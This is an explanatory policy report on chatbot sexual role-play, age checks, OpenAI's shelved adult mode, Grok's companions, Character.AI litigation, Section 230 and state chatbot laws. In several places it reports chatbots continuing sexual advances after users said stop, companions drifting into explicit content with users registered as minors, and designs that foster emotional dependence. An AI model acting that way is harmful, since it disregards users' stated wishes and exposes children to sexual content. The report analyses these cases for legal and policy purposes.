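Unlike a filter on what a chatbot writes, an age check restricts who can use it. If a provider could reliably keep children out, it could in principle let adults role-play whatever they liked. People disagree about whether adults should have that freedom, and no current method can reliably tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old online.

### The case for letting adults choose

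Sexual fantasies are among people's most private thoughts, and a company or government that wants to forbid some of them has to find out what people fantasise about. Many people fantasise about things they would hate in real life. Someone who writes a rape scene with a chatbot may be exploring a fear in a setting they control.

Fiction has long dealt with these subjects. The plot of *Oedipus Rex* depends on incest, and both Ovid's *Metamorphoses* and a good deal of modern romance contain rape. Adults can buy these works without explaining why. Unlike readers, chatbot users help to write the scene, as fan fiction writers also do.

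The practical argument against a ban is that it may push people towards services with no safeguards. Replika users looked for alternatives when Luka removed erotic role-play, and people whom every mainstream company turns away can still use Chub AI. The argument is plausible, but the Replika episode doesn't show how many people left or whether they moved to worse services.

There is certainly demand for intimate chatbots. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, cites a counselling practice's survey of 1,012 American adults, nearly one in three of whom said they had had an intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot. That share seems high, but even a third of it would be a lot of people.

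Adults-only services also raise privacy concerns, because adults have to prove their age to use them. A man who would read an erotic novel may not want to show his passport to a company that also stores his sexual conversations.

### What an adults-only rule leaves alone

Age checks address only one of the four meanings of "illegal scenario", unlawful supply, because they establish the user's age and don't affect the age of the characters. If Chub AI verified that every visitor was an adult, those adults could still use the thousands of characters that Graphika found labelled as sexualised girls.

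If critics are right that simulated abuse works as a rehearsal for real abuse, they should worry most about adults, whom age checks let through. Age checks also don't protect an adult whose companion chatbot keeps making sexual advances after being told to stop.

Allowing sexual content can make abusive scenes harder to block, because the provider has to judge characters' ages, family ties and consent instead of simply refusing all sexual role-play. Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content* reports that some workers at xAI had encountered AI-generated CSAM. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, told the reporters that a company without a hard line faces "more gray areas".

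Supporters of adult access can reply that a provider should have both an age check and a rule against certain scenes. This position is coherent, and OpenAI took roughly the same one, but it then had trouble with both the age check and the rule.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

In February 2025 OpenAI relaxed its written principles to allow erotica in appropriate contexts, as Nolan recounts in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (2025). That August, however, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast that he was proud the company had not added a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT, although it would have increased growth or revenue.

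Two months later Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would write erotica for verified adults from December. When critics objected, he compared the policy to age limits on films and said that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". The investor Mark Cuban replied that he didn't see how the company could keep children out well enough, and that nobody yet knew how addictive such chatbots could be.

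Altman's announcement surprised his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. The announcement came hours after OpenAI had introduced a council of outside advisers on wellbeing, which unanimously opposed the plan in January 2026. Its members thought that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find a way to access it. One member, thinking of users who had died by suicide after becoming attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI told the council that it intended to go ahead anyway.

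Employees had raised similar worries, including that users would drift towards increasingly extreme content. OpenAI planned to start with text only, without erotic images, voice or video.

The launch slipped from December to the first quarter of 2026. In early March OpenAI postponed it again but insisted that it was still coming, and later that month the company shelved it indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content and that its engineers found this training hard to undo in a controlled way. When they used datasets that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out.

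This is some of the best evidence for the objection that adult erotica and illegal scenarios are hard to separate. But it is second-hand, and the reports don't include how many such scenes there were or how hard OpenAI tried to remove them. The company also had commercial reasons to stop, since some investors saw little profit in the feature and a large risk to the company's reputation.

Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) also reports that OpenAI said it would first carry out long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment. In August OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, its set of protections for younger users, but the adult counterpart still had no release date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and the existing restrictions still applied to users who asked for erotica.

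### Grok's companions

xAI went ahead with sexual companions in July 2025. One of the first was a flirtatious anime-style woman who could change into lingerie. Euronews (2025) described an "affection system" in which the user's choices affected how she responded.

Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X*, which covers tests up to January 2026, reports that several companions offered explicit role-play and that the app sent notifications inviting users to continue sexual scenes. Users could unlock clothes for a companion by returning regularly and raise their relationship level by spending time with her.

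Grok's website had no age prompt. The mobile app had one but did not verify the answer. Users who said they were under 18 could talk to only one companion, a cartoon animal, but in long conversations even that companion began to respond in the adult characters' voices and with explicit content.

The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American group that campaigns against pornography, also alleged that the anime companion had described itself as a child after "minimal testing", according to The Christian Post's *NCOSE demands Elon Musk's X remove Grok's pornified AI companion*. If so, even a user verified as an adult could have been role-playing with a fictional minor.

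The company now calls itself SpaceXSI. Its *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on 27 October, set a minimum age of 13 and require a parent's permission up to 17. The company warns that some features may lead to "sexual situations". It promises age-appropriate safeguards "as required by applicable law" but doesn't specify them, so readers can't tell from the terms alone whether the weaknesses found in January remain.

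SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids sexualising children, undressing real people in pictures, and depicting people's likenesses pornographically. It has no rule against sexual role-play between adult characters and doesn't mention rape or incest as themes. But it prohibits content that is illegal in "the relevant jurisdiction", which leaves users to work out how their own country's law applies to fiction.

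Sex appears to be central to Grok's business. *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) cites a report that sexual uses account for "well over half" of Grok's traffic, though the figure doesn't separate conversations from pictures. Pictures have caused most of Grok's legal trouble, and in November 2026 two state attorneys general sued several of Elon Musk's companies over them, according to *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (Scripps News, 2026).

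### Ways of checking age

Age assurance means any method of establishing or estimating whether a user is an adult. Four methods are common.

| Method | How it works | What the user gives up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The user types a date of birth or ticks a box | Almost nothing | Children can lie |
| Documents | A company checks an official ID, often against a live selfie | Name, exact date of birth, face | Some adults have no ID, or won't show it |
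| Face estimation | Software guesses an age from a live selfie | An image of the face | Unreliable for people close to 18 |
| Behavioural prediction | A model infers age from the way someone uses the account | An analysis of habits and topics of conversation | Makes mistakes about both adults and children |

Face estimation has improved, but it still can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested several programs in 2024, the best was off by about three years on average on visa photographs. A provider can allow for this error by asking anyone whose estimated age is under, say, 25 for an identity document. This mostly inconveniences adults in their late teens and early twenties.

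In January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to age prediction* that a model would estimate whether each ChatGPT account belonged to a minor. The model uses the user's stated age, the age of the account, the hours when the user is active, and patterns of use over time. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, it may also consider the general topics people talk about. If the estimate is uncertain, the system applies the protections for under-18s.

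An adult whom the model misclassifies as a teenager can verify their age through Persona, an outside company, by submitting a selfie, an official ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes these within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an estimated age but not the picture or document, and stops predicting that user's age. This arrangement is sensible because OpenAI, which has the user's conversations, doesn't also get a copy of their ID. Users must still trust Persona, however, and some don't want to. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were placed in the teenage version and considered the check an invasion of privacy.

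### How often the checks fail

OpenAI's age-check system at one point mistook about 12 percent of minors for adults, according to the Wall Street Journal. ChatGPT had around 100 million under-age users a week, so about 12 million could have got into adult mode. The Next Web reports an error rate of about 10 percent but describes it as the share of all users the system might misclassify, so the two figures may measure different things.

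OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Neither point establishes whether 12 percent is acceptable for this purpose. The company may have improved the system since.

The most recent outside test isn't encouraging. ChatGPT left Common Sense Media's adult-registered accounts in the adult version, even though the testers mentioned middle-school homework, locker combinations and needing a lift from their parents over the course of more than 160 chats. The model even correctly stated in some replies that the user was 13, but the system that controlled access didn't act on that information.

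The test used too few accounts to estimate an error rate, and its seven days may have been too short for a system that relies on patterns over time. But a teenager looking for sexual role-play could easily open a new account and use it for a week.

The share of minors an age check misses means little without the share of adults it wrongly stops, because a provider could miss no minors by treating everyone as a child. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100,000 are minors, and its check misses 5 percent of the minors and stops 10 percent of the adults. The check admits 5,000 minors and stops 95,000. It also stops 90,000 adults, who are nearly half of the people stopped.

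As with a message filter, the provider can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold, here the score above which the software treats a user as a minor. If the scores of minors and adults each follow a bell curve of the same width, the check in this example could also produce the results in the first and last rows:

| Threshold | Minors missed | Adults stopped | Minors admitted | Adults challenged |
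|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 12% | 4% | 12,000 | 36,000 |
| Medium | 5% | 10% | 5,000 | 90,000 |
| Low | 1% | 27% | 1,000 | 243,000 |

Going from the medium threshold to the low one keeps out 4,000 more minors but also challenges 153,000 more adults. Admitting fewer minors while also challenging fewer adults requires a better model or a different kind of evidence.

A second check can let in some of the adults the first one stopped. If two thirds of those 90,000 adults prove their age with a document or selfie, 60,000 get in and 30,000 give up. But if 2 percent of the 95,000 minors stopped by the first check also get past the second, perhaps with an older brother's help, another 1,900 get in, bringing the total number of minors admitted to 6,900.

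Error rates on real services could be higher than this, because the minors who most want to get in have the strongest reason to imitate adults. A developer who measures the error rate on ordinary teenage accounts will probably underestimate it, since most of those teenagers aren't trying to fool anyone.

### What the Supreme Court has allowed

Governments in the United States can require age checks for some sexual material. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold a Texas law that requires some commercial websites to verify that visitors are adults, using identification or transaction records. The law covers sites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors, which roughly means material that adults have a right to see but that is obscene by the standards for children.

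The pornography industry's trade association, which had won the 2002 case about virtual images, argued that the law burdened adults who wanted lawful material. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, accepted this but considered the burden incidental. He reasoned that states may keep such material from children, and that asking for proof of age is an ordinary way to do it. The law therefore had to pass only intermediate scrutiny, which requires that it serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. In dissent, Justice Kagan argued for strict scrutiny, under which Texas would have had to show that no less restrictive method would work as well.

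The ruling is much easier to apply to a pornography site with a fixed library of videos than to a chatbot, which writes each conversation on request. It isn't obvious what a court should count when applying the one-third threshold to a chatbot. It could count characters, messages or users' time. If it counted conversations, ChatGPT would probably fall below the threshold, because sexual role-play made up about 12 percent of queries in the 2024 analysis. Grok might exceed it, but "sexual uses" include a lot of material that wouldn't meet the legal definition.

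Nor does the ruling settle whether a state could accept a prediction from someone's behaviour as proof of age. Texas asked for stronger evidence.

A law that kept minors away from companion chatbots altogether would be harder to defend under *Paxton*. The majority reasoned that children have no right to material that is obscene for them, but most conversations with a companion chatbot aren't obscene for anyone. In 2011 the Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children because children have free speech rights of their own. Several states have nevertheless written age-check requirements for companion chatbots.

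*Paxton* does not give adults a new right to simulated abuse. A written scene that is obscene under *Miller* remains unprotected even if the provider has verified that the user is an adult.

### Character.AI's ban on minors

The First Amendment restricts governments, not companies, so Character.AI was free to exclude minors from its chats. In October 2025, it announced that it would do so. The company limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day, then reduced that limit until the full ban took effect in late November. They could still use other features, such as tools for making stories and videos. Character.AI said it would identify minors who had given a false age by combining its own age-prediction model with outside services, including Persona.

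Barring minors from chatting at all goes much further than an age limit on erotica, since it also blocks non-sexual role-play, such as a 16-year-old's chat with a wizard character. It is simpler for a company that has struggled to keep romance out of teenagers' chats, because the company no longer has to work out which conversations are suitable for minors.

There is little public evidence of how well the ban has worked. The attorneys general's figure of 2.1 million minors' accounts doesn't show that it failed, because minors may keep an account without being able to chat. The figure presumably covers only accounts that the company has already identified as belonging to minors. The ban fails when the company mistakes a minor for an adult, and the company can't count the accounts where this happens.

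Character.AI's ban probably worked best on teenagers who gave their real age. For those who didn't, it depends on the same kind of age prediction that failed to move Common Sense Media's accounts on ChatGPT. Testers could run the same experiment on Character.AI by registering as adults, behaving like 13-year-olds and recording how long they can keep chatting.

Even if Character.AI's ban worked perfectly, it would protect children only on that platform. A teenager who loses access to a favourite character there may find a copy of its character card on a site that doesn't check ages.

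## User misuse, protected speech or defective product

Suppose a 15-year-old gets past an age check, opens a character that a stranger wrote, and ends up in a sexual role-play. The teenager's parents may claim that the provider sold a defective product. The provider may reply that the teenager broke its terms, or that the First Amendment protects the conversation as speech. Who should pay depends on which description applies.

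Providers' terms treat harmful scenes as user misuse. McGlynn and colleagues found that xAI makes users responsible for whatever its chatbot writes, and that Character.AI does much the same. On this view, the company can ban the user, and anyone who was hurt should sue the user. That fits the case of the Massachusetts stalker, who deliberately set up chatbots to torment a real woman, but not a chatbot that makes advances nobody asked for. The argument is also weak when the user is a child, because children can usually cancel contracts they have made. Under product law, manufacturers are also generally expected to plan for misuse they can foresee, including something as obvious as teenagers lying about their age.

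Character.AI has argued in court that its chatbot's output is protected speech. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct When Role Playing Chatbots Allegedly Harm Minors* summarises the company's position that courts have repeatedly dismissed negligence and product claims over speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide, and that users have a right to receive what the chatbot writes. If courts accept this, most claims fail at the start, unless the output falls into an unprotected category such as obscenity.

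Families and some states argue that the product is defective. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries that a defect causes even if it took reasonable care. Plaintiffs typically combine claims of defective design, failure to warn and negligence, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The alleged defect may be a missing age check, a weak filter, or training that rewards engagement.

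### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 long made such suits against American websites rare. Under it, a court can't treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a libel on a forum, the victim can sue the user but generally not the forum. The defence doesn't apply to federal crimes, so it could not have protected Thomas Alan Arthur, who went to prison over stories that other people had written for his site.

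Social media companies still rely on Section 230. After a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had harmed a young woman's mental health, Meta argued that she was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

A companion app has a weaker claim to protection under Section 230 because its own model writes the replies. The law counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as its provider. The model's sentences usually didn't exist until it produced them, though a company could argue that the model only recombines its training text and the user's prompts. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said it doesn't cover generative AI, but courts don't have to follow them.

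Courts have begun to hear cases about AI-written text. Techdirt reports that a Munich court held that Google's AI summaries of search results are Google's own content, and temporarily barred the company from spreading false claims about two publishers. German law has no Section 230, but the court drew the same distinction between producing content and pointing to other people's content. In the United States, a court ordered Google in July 2026 to defend a suit over false statements that its AI had made about an activist, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Both cases concern false claims about real people or companies, which are rare in fictional role-play.

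Section 230 has also become less useful to the companies it does cover. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court held that the law is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick objects in Techdirt that the law's main benefit was to end bad cases before legal costs mounted.

### When one user writes the character and another plays

Character platforms are harder to classify because users write the character cards but the provider's model composes the replies. Section 230 probably protects a platform from civil suits over hosting the cards, but probably not from suits over the replies.

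If a character card describes a fictional minor in a sexual situation and the chatbot's opening message repeats the description word for word, the provider can plausibly say that the card's author supplied whatever was unlawful. That defence is much weaker twenty messages later, if the model has added acts and details that neither the card's author nor the person chatting wrote. In older cases about websites, courts asked whether the site had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. Courts applying this test to a chat might have to examine it message by message.

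The complaint in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the first major lawsuit over a companion chatbot, alleged that user-made characters rely mainly on the company's programming and training data. This is plausible for the wording of replies, but the whole abusive premise can come from the character card, the description a user writes to define the character.

Pennsylvania sued Character.AI's owner in May 2026 over a user-made character that allegedly offered psychiatric assessments and claimed seven years of practice, according to the law firm Dechert. If a court holds the company responsible for the character's medical claims, it would have little reason to treat a user-made character's sexual advances differently.

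### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. According to the complaint, he had started using Character.AI in April 2023, when its app was rated suitable for 12-year-olds. He fell in love with a chatbot modelled on a television character and took part in romantic and sexual role-play with several chatbots, including a conversation in which one played an adult relative.

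In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025) go ahead. She assumed that the facts alleged in the complaint were true, as courts do at this stage. Her order therefore decided which claims Garcia could try to prove, and did not find that the chatbot caused the death.

Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' right to receive information, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but in her view it had not adequately explained how they were similar. She also drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Barrett wondered whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves the removal of hateful posts to a language model. That opinion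 did not address dialogue written by a chatbot.

The law professor Eric Goldman thinks this part of the order is plainly wrong. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the court should have asked who the speaker was. The free-speech group FIRE asked to support an early appeal with its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025).

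Goldman's argument is stronger. People read a chatbot's replies for their meaning, and it would be strange if a story lost all protection because a model had drafted it. But treating the output as speech wouldn't settle every case. The First Amendment doesn't protect fraud or obscenity, and under *Paxton* states can do more to keep sexual material from minors than from adults.

Goldman also suggests that the company stressed its users' rights more than its own because claiming the chatbot's words as its own speech would have made it harder to deny being their publisher in a later case. That claim would also have made a Section 230 defense harder, since the company would need to show that someone else had provided the words. Conway's order doesn't discuss Section 230.

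On product liability, Conway separated the app's design from the ideas in it. American courts have refused to treat the content of *Dungeons & Dragons* books as a product. A Florida court did accept that the Lyft app was a product, in a case where a man hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the app's design had distracted the driver. Garcia complained about sexual conversations, which are content, but also that the app didn't confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, gave characters human mannerisms and didn't let users exclude indecent material. Conway allowed the product claims so far as they concerned these alleged design defects.

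Goldman replies that nobody can describe the defects without describing what the app says to people. He is right about a filter, which is defective only if it lets through something it should have blocked. His objection is less convincing when the alleged defect is a missing report button. He also argued that an app can't be defective for lacking an age check, because the First Amendment prohibited governments from requiring one. *Paxton* undermined that argument soon afterwards, though only for sites with a lot of sexual material.

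One of Garcia's claims depended directly on the sexual role-play. In Florida, it is a crime for someone to simulate sexual activity live over the internet when they should know that a child under 16 is watching. Garcia argued that breaking this law was automatically negligent. Conway let the claim proceed because neither side had properly argued whether a written scene counts as simulated sexual activity.

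She dismissed only the claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on Garcia. Florida courts usually require offensive physical contact for such a claim, and have held that explicit sexual comments are not enough. The conduct was also directed at Garcia's son rather than at her.

In January 2026, Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle Garcia's suit and others brought by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The documents filed that week disclosed no terms, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit alleging chatbot pushed teen* (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the case. The final dismissal came in October, according to Jones's *Character.AI’s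 December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (2026). No jury heard the evidence, and other courts are free to disagree with Conway. The speech defence is still disputed elsewhere, including in a widow's suit alleging that ChatGPT helped a gunman, described in Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

### The states and the bankruptcy

State attorneys general can sue without waiting for an injured family to do so. Kentucky became the first state to bring a chatbot harm case when it sued Character Technologies and its founders on 8 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The state alleges that the company marketed the platform as safe for young people while exposing them to sexual content and self-harm material, and collected children's data without parental consent.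 It seeks $2,000 for each wilful violation. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) found no ruling on the allegations in the papers it reviewed.

Kentucky can try to prove that the company's safety claims were false, so it doesn't have to show that a chatbot caused a particular death, which is usually harder. The state also uses the language of product liability, calling the service "defective and unreasonably dangerous", according to MLex's *Kentucky AG's lawsuit over chatbot safety*.

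Eight other states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that their complaints share long passages and often echo earlier claims against Meta. On the same day, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in Character.AI's bankruptcy. The states had found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law, according to *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026). They also warned that the company's restrictions on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them.

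The bankruptcy limits what any of these claims is worth. Character Technologies had more than $50 million in debt when it filed, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The winning bids for its assets total just over $52 million, including $20 million from Disney for a licence to some of its technology and certain legal claims, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. Buyers in such sales usually take the assets free of old claims, so someone who won a large judgment over past conduct might collect very little.

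This makes Conway's rulings on Google more important. She let Garcia sue Google as the maker of a component, based on the allegation that it had contributed technology and helped build it into the app. She also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly assisted with a dangerous product. Goldman fears that her reasoning could make any company that supplies a model strictly liable for what other companies build with it. Such a rule would give Meta and OpenAI a strong reason to check which sexual chatbots run on their models. It might also lead them to stop supplying small developers, including harmless ones.

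### Product liability in the EU and Britain

The EU's 2024 product liability directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. Damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health, which could cover a user who became clinically depressed but not one who was only disgusted.

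However, the directive doesn't treat information as a product, and its recitals exclude the content of digital files such as e-books. A provider could argue that an abusive reply is information, while the claimant argues that it results from defective software. European courts may therefore have to distinguish design from content, much as Conway did.

In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product as "any goods or electricity". A chatbot inside a talking doll would probably be covered as part of the doll, but the same chatbot on a website probably wouldn't be, because it isn't a physical thing. A claimant would have to rely on negligence and prove that the provider was careless. McGlynn and colleagues want Parliament to reform the Act and give people a clear right to sue chatbot services.

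### Claims without an individual victim

A civil claim normally requires an injured person. When an adult requests and receives a rape scene between fictional adults, the characters have no legal claim and the user has received what they wanted. The user might later claim that the role-play made them dependent, but the provider would reply that the user chose it.

Women as a group might suffer if such scenes made sexual violence seem normal. But American federal courts require each plaintiff to show a concrete injury of their own, and a general worsening of attitudes isn't one. A woman whom a user later raped could show such an injury, but she would also have to prove that the role-play contributed to the attack, and the research on simulated abuse is far too limited to help her do so. In 2002 a federal appeals court rejected a similar claim in *James v. Meow Media*, in which the parents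 of murdered students blamed video games, films and websites for a school shooting.

If a user puts a real person's name and face into a sexual chatbot, that person has their own legal claim, perhaps for harassment or misuse of their likeness, even if every participant enjoyed the conversation.

### What the Federal Trade Commission has done

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive or unfair business practices even if no individual has sued. Three of its dealings with chatbots are easy to confuse.

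In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to answer questions about companion chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm to children. The agency was conducting a study and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law. It can publish its findings or use them to open investigations.

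The subpoenas came in 2026 as part of an investigation into possible consumer protection violations by OpenAI and Anthropic, and the FTC confirmed them in October. CBS News reported that they sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, so the investigation covers much more than companion chatbots. A subpoena demands evidence but doesn't charge anyone with a violation.

In the third matter, the Tech Justice Law Project and two youth groups sent the FTC a complaint about Replika in January 2025. The project's director also represented Garcia. The three organizations alleged that Luka had used misleading testimonials and unsupported health claims to sell the app, and had designed it to make users emotionally dependent. They also objected to prompts to subscribe during romantic or sexual conversations, which many of the Replika reviews also describe. Anyone can send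 the FTC a complaint, and the agency doesn't have to investigate or reply. Luka was not among the seven companies in the 2025 study.

Deception would be the easier charge for the FTC to bring against a sexual chatbot company that had promised protections that didn't work. That charge wouldn't help much against Chub AI, which openly advertises what it offers. To prove unfairness, the agency must show a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. It would be hard to show that an adult who searched for an abusive scene couldn't reasonably have avoided it.

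The agency can require companies to delete models as well as pay money. Jones describes settlements in which it made WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo delete models built on children's data, and the photo company Everalbum delete models built on biometric data. The attorneys general cite such orders in the Character.AI bankruptcy. A similar order against a companion app could remove a model trained on children's sexual conversations, whereas a fine would leave it in use.

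### Testing the design-defect argument

To prove a design defect, plaintiffs in many American states must identify a reasonable safer design that would have prevented or reduced the harm. The strength of such a claim depends heavily on who chose the role-play scenario.

| Scene | Who chose it | Safer design | Would it have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot keeps making advances after an adult tells it to stop | Not the user | A stop control that doesn't depend on the model | Almost certainly |
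| A chatbot starts a sexual scene with a child who has given their real age | Not the child | A block on sexual role-play for minors' accounts | The sexual scene, probably; a later suicide is much harder to judge |
| A teenager registered as an adult asks for a sexual scene | The teenager | A stronger age check | Perhaps, unless the teenager got past it or went elsewhere |
| An adult asks for a rape scene between adults | The adult | A model that refuses | It would prevent the scene, but the user has no obvious injury |

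The first case is the clearest. When Replika users set the chatbot to be a friend and it continued to make sexual advances, the setting failed, much like a brake that doesn't slow a car. A plaintiff could call that a defect without arguing about which ideas a chatbot may express.

Garcia's case was closer to the second. A safer design was available, at least for the sexual content, because Luka had switched off Replika's erotic role-play two months before her son joined Character.AI. But that design might not have saved his life, since he might have become just as attached to a character that never mentioned sex. Garcia's lawyers would therefore also have had to show that the human mannerisms or some other feature contributed to his death.

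The user's choice to seek out a sexual scene is a much better defence for a company when the user is an adult than when the user is a teenager. Courts expect less judgement from children than from adults, and a company that attracts children can expect them to make such choices. A chatbot that writes an abusive scene at an adult's request is working as its provider intended, and a court would struggle to call that a defect without deciding that the scene itself was unacceptable. Legislators can make that decision openly, subject to the First Amendment.

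## Laws written for companion chatbots

American states have begun to pass laws on companion chatbots, but few of these laws address what an adult may role-play. The laws deal with suicidal users, people who might mistake a chatbot for a person, and increasingly children. Each law also has to define a companion chatbot, which is difficult because the same model can explain algebra and play a jealous husband.

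### Who is covered

New York's first law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) describes an "AI companion" as a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship. The system must retain information from earlier conversations, ask unprompted emotional questions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Because all three are required, a chatbot that role-plays a rape but retains nothing from earlier conversations wouldn't qualify.

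The law excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help, so a company's advertising can affect whether the law applies to it. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is mainly a tool for work and study, even though sexual role-play was the second most common use in the MIT analysis of its logs.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, defines companion chatbots by what they can do. It covers systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It excludes customer service bots, simple voice-controlled speakers, and video-game characters that talk only about the game and can't discuss sex, self-harm or mental health.

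New York's second law, the State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), is much broader than its first. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026. It covers any generative AI system that people can write or speak to and that provides "ongoing, adaptive responses", a definition that includes nearly every modern chatbot.

A narrower New Hampshire law has been in force since January 2026. According to the law firm Orrick's *New Hampshire*, it applies to online services, including AI chat programs, whose "sole purpose" is open-ended generated conversation. A provider whose product also searches the web or generates images could argue that conversation isn't its sole purpose.

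No court has yet interpreted these definitions, so the table shows how they would probably apply.

| Service | New York's 2025 law | New York's S9051B | California | New Hampshire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | Arguable | Covered | Probably covered | Doubtful, as it does more than chat |
| Character platform | Covered where characters remember users and ask uninvited emotional questions | Covered | Probably covered | Arguable |
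| Video-game character | Usually not covered | Covered if a generative model writes its replies | Not covered if it keeps to the game | Not covered |
| Uncensored text site | Not covered if it has no memory | Covered | Probably covered | Probably covered |

The first New York law might not cover an uncensored site, because such a site does less to imitate a relationship than a companion app that asks how the user slept. The uncensored site may still be more dangerous. Lawmakers wrote the definition with emotional attachment in mind, but a user can role-play an abusive scene without feeling attached to the chatbot.

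### Lobbying over the exemptions

S9051B passed both houses unanimously, but its sponsor, Alex Bores, said technology and business groups had strongly opposed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The Business Council of New York State, the state's main business lobby, objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version would cover homework tutors, coding assistants, shopping assistants and language-learning apps, which it said didn't pose the dangers the bill was meant to address.

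The complaint still partly applies to the final text. S9051B exempts chatbots provided solely for customer service, for a company's internal use, or for efficiency, research or technical assistance. Customer service and research tools must also be unable to respond on other subjects. A homework tutor might count as research assistance, but it would lose the exemption if it could also chat about a pupil's weekend. It would then break the law if it implied that it was the pupil's teacher, because S9051B bars chatbots from claiming a professional relationship with a minor.

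An exemption based on a product's main purpose, which businesses prefer, would leave the most widely used chatbots outside the law. A general assistant can be mainly a productivity tool and still act out a sexual scene with a 14-year-old. S9051B exempts a tool only if it cannot stray from its purpose. That requirement is strict, but it depends on what the tool does, not on how the company describes it.

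An earlier California bill, *AB 1064* (2025), would have banned companion chatbots for children if they were foreseeably capable of certain harms, including sexually explicit interactions. The state Senate removed several provisions and types of product from the bill that had drawn opposition, but Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed it, saying that it might unintentionally keep minors off these products altogether.

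OpenAI supported the next California bill, SB 1119, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The bill requires companies to take "reasonable measures" against harmful replies, which is much easier to comply with than a ban based on what a chatbot can do.

### The twelve state laws

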